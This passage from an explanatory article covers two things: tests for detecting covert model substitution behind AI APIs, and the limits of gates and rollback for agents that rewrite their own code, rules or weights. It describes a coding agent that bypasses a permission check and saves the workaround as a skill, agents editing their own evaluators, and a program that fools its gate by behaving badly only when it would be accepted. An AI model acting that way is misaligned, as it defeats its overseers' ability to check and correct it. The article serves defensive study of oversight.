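AI services have no equivalent of the car's port. A reply usually includes the model's name, but the customer has to trust it. DeepSeek, for example, kept accepting requests under an old name after replacing the model behind it. Customers who buy access through a reseller have even more reason to check, since the reseller can save money by quietly using a cheaper model.

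One way to check is to collect many replies to the same prompts from the suspect interface and from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a measure of how similar two replies are, such as the share of positions where they have the same character. It then calculates

difference = (average similarity within the trusted replies) + (average similarity within the suspect replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

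If the trusted and suspect replies come from the same model, a trusted reply resembles a suspect one about as much as it resembles another trusted one, so the difference is close to zero. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can pool the replies and split them at random many times, measuring the difference each time. Researchers applied this test to 31 commercial interfaces offering Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 gave a different distribution of replies from the weights Meta had released.

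The test responds to any change in the distribution of replies, including one caused by a new system prompt or a higher temperature (a setting that makes replies more varied). Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried it on five models under six combinations of prompts and settings in *KBF*. It caught all 60 substitutions but also raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials where the model had not been substituted. Those alarms are a serious fault in a test meant to expose dishonest resellers. A customer who wants to know about every change might welcome some of them, although they don't show what changed.

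### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' own method, KBF, tests models with questions about obscure numerical facts. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, so those questions can't be used to tell models apart. If a fact is too obscure, a model gives a different guess each time. KBF uses questions between these extremes, where a model keeps giving the same answer while other models often give a different one. The answer doesn't have to be right, and a repeated mistake can be especially distinctive. On such questions, the four models that the researchers studied in most detail matched their own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

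The tester stores the trusted model's answers, asks it the same questions again to see how often its answers change, and calculates a cautious upper limit, p₀, on that rate. The suspect interface fails if its answers differ from the stored ones so often that a rate of p₀ would produce at least that many differences less than 5% of the time.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 questions, and the model's own answers were inconsistent on 1.3% of them, or about three. That gives a p₀ of about 4.4%. At that rate, 16 or more disagreements would occur about 4% of the time, so an interface fails if at least 16 of its 224 answers differ.

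The main experiment compared 16 models in three price tiers:

| What replaced the advertised model | Pairs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model from the same family, in the same or a cheaper tier | 12 | All detected |
| A model from another family, in the same or a cheaper tier | 143 | All detected |
| A model from a more expensive tier | 85 | Most detected |
| Nothing | 16 | No false alarms |

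A second round in September 2026 included newer models and produced no false alarms in 28 trials. The false-alarm rate could still be several percent after 44 clean trials. One check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding question preparation. When Fang and colleagues checked 28 interfaces from six resellers, seven failed, including six advertised as Claude models. The test can't show why they failed.

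### What the tests miss

KBF is best at catching a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model. DeepSeek's move from V4 Pro to the smaller Flash was that kind of change. An ordinary update usually moves to a better model, where detection was less complete. None of the 16 models was a lightly retrained copy of another, so the perfect scores are little evidence that KBF can detect small changes to weights. If an update to Sonnet raised its disagreements from 1.3% to 4%, it would nearly always pass, because 4% of 224 is only nine answers. An update could also change when a model refuses a request or calls a tool without changing any of the facts it remembers.

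Outsiders can detect much smaller changes if the interface reports the probability of each token, though many interfaces don't. Chauvin and colleagues found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that averaging these probabilities over repeated requests could reveal a single step of fine-tuning.

KBF is designed to ignore changes in prompts and settings, so it raised no false alarms under any of the six combinations where the older test gave wrong results. For the same reason, it would probably have missed all three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

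Gradual rollouts are also hard to detect. In simulations where only some requests went to a substitute model, a two-round version of KBF reached 95% detection once the substitute's share of requests reached a threshold, which ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the pair of models. A trial on 1% of traffic would go unnoticed. A reseller might also avoid detection by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the real model, although testers can make this harder by generating new questions.

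To detect an update to the original company's model, a customer needs answers saved from before the update. A reseller's copy and the official interface may change together, in which case comparing them with each other would not reveal the update.

### What careful customers do

A customer can often learn more by testing the task that matters than by identifying the model. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) recommend a routine for industrial plants where a language model suggests how to recover from a fault and a separate program, the validator, checks each suggestion. The operator pins the model and records its identifier with every decision. After each update, the operator replays a fixed set of recorded faults and accepts the new version only if the validator approves its suggestions. The wording doesn't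 have to match, which is sensible because a model's replies can vary even without an update. Vyas and colleagues also advise fixing the format of the model's output, because they expect an update to break the format more often than the reasoning. They don't measure how many bad updates these practices catch.

For the invoice agent, the recorded cases should include forged invoices, amounts just above and below the limit, and suppliers a user has banned. Some should begin in the middle of a session, with an invoice approved but not yet paid. While the tests run, new invoices can wait or go to a person. If 200 cases chosen at random from past work all pass, the customer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar work is below about 1.5%. Hand-picked cases are better at catching a known fault that has returned.

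This works best when the customer controls the date of the update. Pinning a model doesn't stop the prompt or the servers from changing, so the customer should also replay the cases on a schedule. With a daily replay, a bad change could still go unnoticed for almost a day, so it makes sense to hold large payments until the next replay succeeds.

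## What can be guaranteed when a system keeps updating itself?

Replaying test cases once a day works when updates are rare, but some agents now change themselves while they work. One edited its own code sixteen times during a single task.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these changes by depth. An agent can edit its memory, skills and tools, the harness that runs it, or its model's weights. In each case, the agent proposes a change based on experience, and an acceptance step adopts or discards it. Deeper changes affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse.

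Chen and colleagues argue that the safety of such agents is a property of the transitions between versions, which they call state-transition safety. Their example is an instruction to choose the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. On a web page, this is an untrusted claim. If the agent saves it as a preference, it affects later choices for that user, and if it becomes a workflow rule, it can affect many later tasks. The words stay the same but gain authority, much as the mark "approved" did in the payments agent. Success on one task also doesn't justify wider use. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, earns a high score for finishing the task, and stores the workaround as a reusable skill.

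### Rules that have to pass a replay

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let an agent write new rules for itself but leave the decision to keep them to a separate program. The process has four stages:

1. **Detect.** After each turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress. If the scores stall at a low level or fall well below their peak, it looks for a specific fault, such as a wrong tool call.
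2. **Notice.** The harness records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice and writes a rule, such as checking a file's path before deleting it.
4. **Validate.** The harness replays recorded sessions with the rule in force and decides whether to keep it.

By default, the last stage replays up to three sessions that had the original failure and up to two protected sessions, in which something previously worked. The rule must raise the relevant score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session. No measured score may fall by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

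If the harness can't replay sessions, it monitors the next three. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points, and it doesn't check any protected sessions. When there is no earlier record, it treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so a rule can pass even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions.

Tayebati and colleagues tested the harness with four models on AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and τ²-bench (customer service). The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244. It rejected 383 because of replay results. Of these, 211 had fixed their original failure but made a protected session worse, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted them.

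Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. The researchers didn't test the same agents with the gate switched off, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the gate.

In one run, performance fell even though every permanent rule had passed. GPT-5.6 Luna began AppWorld slightly ahead of the same agent without the harness and ended slightly behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted or competed for the model's attention. The harness also replays its stored failures under all the active rules together, but this decline was a small average shift across tasks, many of which it had never stored.

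All these scores measure how reliably the agent completes tasks, not whether it acts safely. A rule also takes effect during its trial, so if a payments agent wrote a rule to skip approval for familiar suppliers, it could make a bad payment before the harness rejected the rule.

### An agent that edits its own code

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets an agent rewrite most of the program that runs it. This program, called the executor, builds the model's prompts, supplies its tools and determines when to attempt further improvements. A protected layer underneath stores the history, files and credentials.

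The executor's source code sits in the agent's workspace, so the agent can edit it with its ordinary coding tools. The agent then requests activation of the new version from a separate program, the guardian, which builds the code and runs its check. If the check passes, the new executor takes over and the task continues with its history and files intact. Otherwise the old executor stays. By default, the guardian checks only that the code builds, so it would accept an executor that builds but sends every invoice straight to the bank.

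The researchers tested Exo on a game based on RuneScape, on AppWorld, on diagnosing faults in running services (SREGym), and on a series of coding problems (Continual Learning Bench). None of these tests measured whether Exo's edits to itself preserved a safety property. It passed 96.9% of new AppWorld tasks, the same share as an agent that couldn't edit itself, and its model cost was 61% lower. In the game, it made its sixteen edits while training a character's combat skills, and finished for about half the cost of two other coding agents. It cost more than both on quests, which offered little repeated work.

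### The argument by induction

A gate seems to offer a guarantee that lasts through any number of updates. Let P be a safety property and v₀, v₁, v₂, … the successive versions. Suppose that

P holds for v₀, and whenever P holds for vₖ and the gate accepts vₖ₊₁, P holds for vₖ₊₁.

Then P holds for every version. This is the invariance argument used for single runs, with versions in place of states.

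Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that Exo never loses its history, however the agent rewrites its executor. The history starts out intact, and every operation on it goes through the protected layer, which permits only operations that keep the earlier records. They prove in the same way that if the guardian accepts only executors with a given property, every installed executor has that property at the moment of installation. With the default guardian, the property is that the code builds.

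The proof assumes the agent can't reach the protected layer by another route. Krentsel and colleagues note that the development setup they provide, which is broadly writable, doesn't enforce this.

For live updates, P also has to cover the state each version inherits. A gate that tested only fresh starts would have allowed the $800 payment.

### When the gate tests less than the property

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that a system can get worse at every update while its test score rises. Suppose a gate scores an agent on ten tasks and counts an answer only if it arrives within a time limit. The first version solves all ten correctly but slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

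| Updates accepted | Correct within the time limit | Correct with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's measurements are accurate, and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget, which would reveal the loss in this example. This wouldn't help if the missing property were unrelated to time, such as whether the agent asks before spending money.

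### When the system can influence its tests

An agent that can edit its evaluator can make any change pass. The Self-Healing Harness keeps the evaluator, recorded sessions and promotion rules out of the agent's reach, but its designers assume that the agent isn't trying to get around them. Gong and colleagues warn of a slower problem, in which an evaluator's blind spots may grow with each round if developers revise it using outputs it selected earlier.

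An agent can also exploit a gate that it can't edit. Moser and colleagues describe a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so the gate's decision is always wrong. They use this program to prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, a limit like the one Gupta and colleagues found for live updates. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't remove the limit. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to find, but an agent can learn about the gate from its decisions.

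A strict time limit blocks this trick because the program can't finish running the gate in the time the gate allows it. The limit doesn't prevent the decline shown in the table.

Reusing test data creates a statistical version of the same dependence. When an operator uses a set of test inputs to choose the next model, later candidates depend on those inputs, even if no model is trained on them. Usama and Qadir therefore require fresh traffic for each certificate, or a much stricter test. With four candidates per update and one always promoted, reusing data means dividing the tenth certificate's allowed error rate by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

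### When small changes add up

Suppose each update changes 1% of an agent's decisions, independently of earlier updates, and no later update restores an old answer. After n updates, the share of decisions that differ from the original is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The total is 9.6% after ten updates and 63% after 100. Real updates may overlap more than this calculation assumes. Usama and Qadir found that different updates tend to change the same close decisions, so the total would grow more slowly.

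Adding the limits for each update bounds total leakage without assuming independence. If each certificate limits leakage to 1% of all traffic, the total is at most 10% after ten updates, but after 100 the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound also covers only inputs outside every envelope the developer has declared. If ten updates each declare a separate 5% of traffic, half of all traffic is outside the guarantee.

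Permitted drops in quality add up in the same way. If each new version is allowed to score half a point below the last, twenty updates can lose ten points without any of them failing a test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on medical prediction models in which this is called "bio-creep".

An operator can limit how far small losses add up across updates by comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well as with the current one. The Self-Healing Harness similarly compares each replayed session's score with the score recorded when it first stored that session. Repeated small losses on a session would therefore eventually cause an update to fail the test, provided the harness selected that session for replay.

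### Dividing the error rate

Each statistical certificate also has a chance of being wrong. If twenty unacceptable candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

To keep the total at 5%, the operator has to divide it among the updates. For a planned series of 100, each test can have an error rate of 0.05%. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, Wu and colleagues suggest giving test number k an error rate of

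5% / (k(k + 1)).

These rates add up to 5% however long the series lasts. Failed attempts count too, because every test is another chance to accept a bad update. The table applies this rule to the simplest leakage test, with a 5% limit, a sample size fixed in advance and no changed decisions.

| Test number | Error rate allowed | Unchanged decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 72 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 151 |
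| 100 | 0.0005% | 239 |

A single test at a 5% error rate needs 59, so a candidate that changes nothing outside its envelope requires only modest extra testing. Detecting small improvements in noisy scores requires more. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test limited to 512 observations detected a small improvement 29% of the time at a 5% error rate, but only 4.6% of the time at the lower error rate allowed for the tenth test.

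Another experiment simulated repeated updates to a program that calculates integrals. When the program adopted any change that did well on eight trial problems, 76.5% of runs included at least one update that didn't improve it. When the allowed error rate was divided among the updates, none of 2,000 runs included such an update, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each update separately at 5% also produced no such errors and needed fewer evaluations, so this experiment doesn't show a benefit from dividing the rate. In other simulations, dividing the rate did reduce errors, mostly by rejecting changes that had no effect.

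A strict lifetime limit on error can eventually stop useful updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a gate that judges updates by features on which safe and unsafe updates overlap. If the gate's permitted error falls about as fast as in the table, the expected number of good updates it accepts is finite, however long the system runs. In one example, the average scores of safe and unsafe updates differ by one standard deviation, and the gate is allowed one expected error in a million decisions. It can then accept at most about 87 good updates in a million attempts. A gate that could prove half of the attempted updates safe would accept 500,000.

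This result assumes that the gate gets no better evidence about later updates than about earlier ones. An operator can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence each time, as in the table, but then each update takes longer to approve.

### The ideal of proof

A gate that required proof would have no error rate to divide. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. It then searches for a replacement program together with a proof that

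expected utility after switching now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is.

The machine must prove that a replacement is better than keeping its current code and continuing to search, so it doesn't switch to a small improvement when waiting has a better expected result. When it finds a proof, it runs the replacement, which may even change the proof searcher.

The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and a physical machine would also be limited by time and memory. Moser and colleagues show that, for general programs, any gate that relies on proof misses infinitely many real improvements. This is acceptable for safety because the old version keeps running when an improvement is missed. But a correct proof can still approve an unsafe change if the axioms omit a safety requirement. If the utility function rewards prompt payment and omits the $500 limit, the machine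 could correctly prove that it should remove the limit. Nobody has axioms that describe a large language model and its users well enough to apply the method to an AI assistant.

A different difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, consider an agent that wants to approve a successor with the same axioms. The successor will act only after proving that its action is safe. The first agent can't predict every action, so it needs a general principle:

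if the axioms prove that an action is safe, then it is safe.

Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this in general. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The agent could therefore trust only those of its successor's conclusions that it can already prove from its own axioms. If it could prove that implication for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

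One reply is to give the successor weaker axioms, which the first agent can prove reliable. But each successor then needs a still weaker successor, so only a fixed number of generations is possible. Another is to replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and eventually comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. This holds only in the long run, so it gives no error rate for any particular update.

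An agent can also prove that the payment limit will hold without knowing how its successor reasons, if the limit is enforced by a gate that no version can alter. This works only for rules that such a gate can check.

### What rollback can restore

When a bad change gets past the gate, the operator can try to undo it. Exo can separately restore the executor's code, its stored data and its workspace. The history stays intact, so the agent can still see what it tried and why that failed.

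Restoring only one part of the system is another live update. If an operator restores Monday's code but keeps Thursday's memories, the old code has to work with data it didn't produce, and nobody may have tested that combination. A restored workspace can also be incomplete. Krentsel and colleagues note that snapshots made with Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, don't include the memory of running processes. If a faulty executor freezes, something outside it must have the authority to stop it and start another.

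Rollback can't recover payments already sent. Wu and colleagues point out that it also can't recover the time and money the agent spent while running the bad version, or the better changes it might have found on a different path.

Changes derived from a bad update are harder to find than the update itself. Suppose a payments agent writes a note that a certain supplier doesn't need approval, then turns the note into a skill. Another agent copies the skill, and developers later train a model on both agents' work. Deleting the note leaves the skill, the copy and the trained weights in place. An operator who records the source of each change can at least find the skill and its copy, but removing the note's influence from the weights may require returning to an earlier model.

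Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well such repairs work. A repair has to close every route by which the bad change can affect a later decision, because an attacker needs only one. The agent may also write the same rule again, because the situation that led to it hasn't changed and the old note may still be in its history. Operators should therefore let a repaired agent resume learning in a test environment before restoring its access to the bank.
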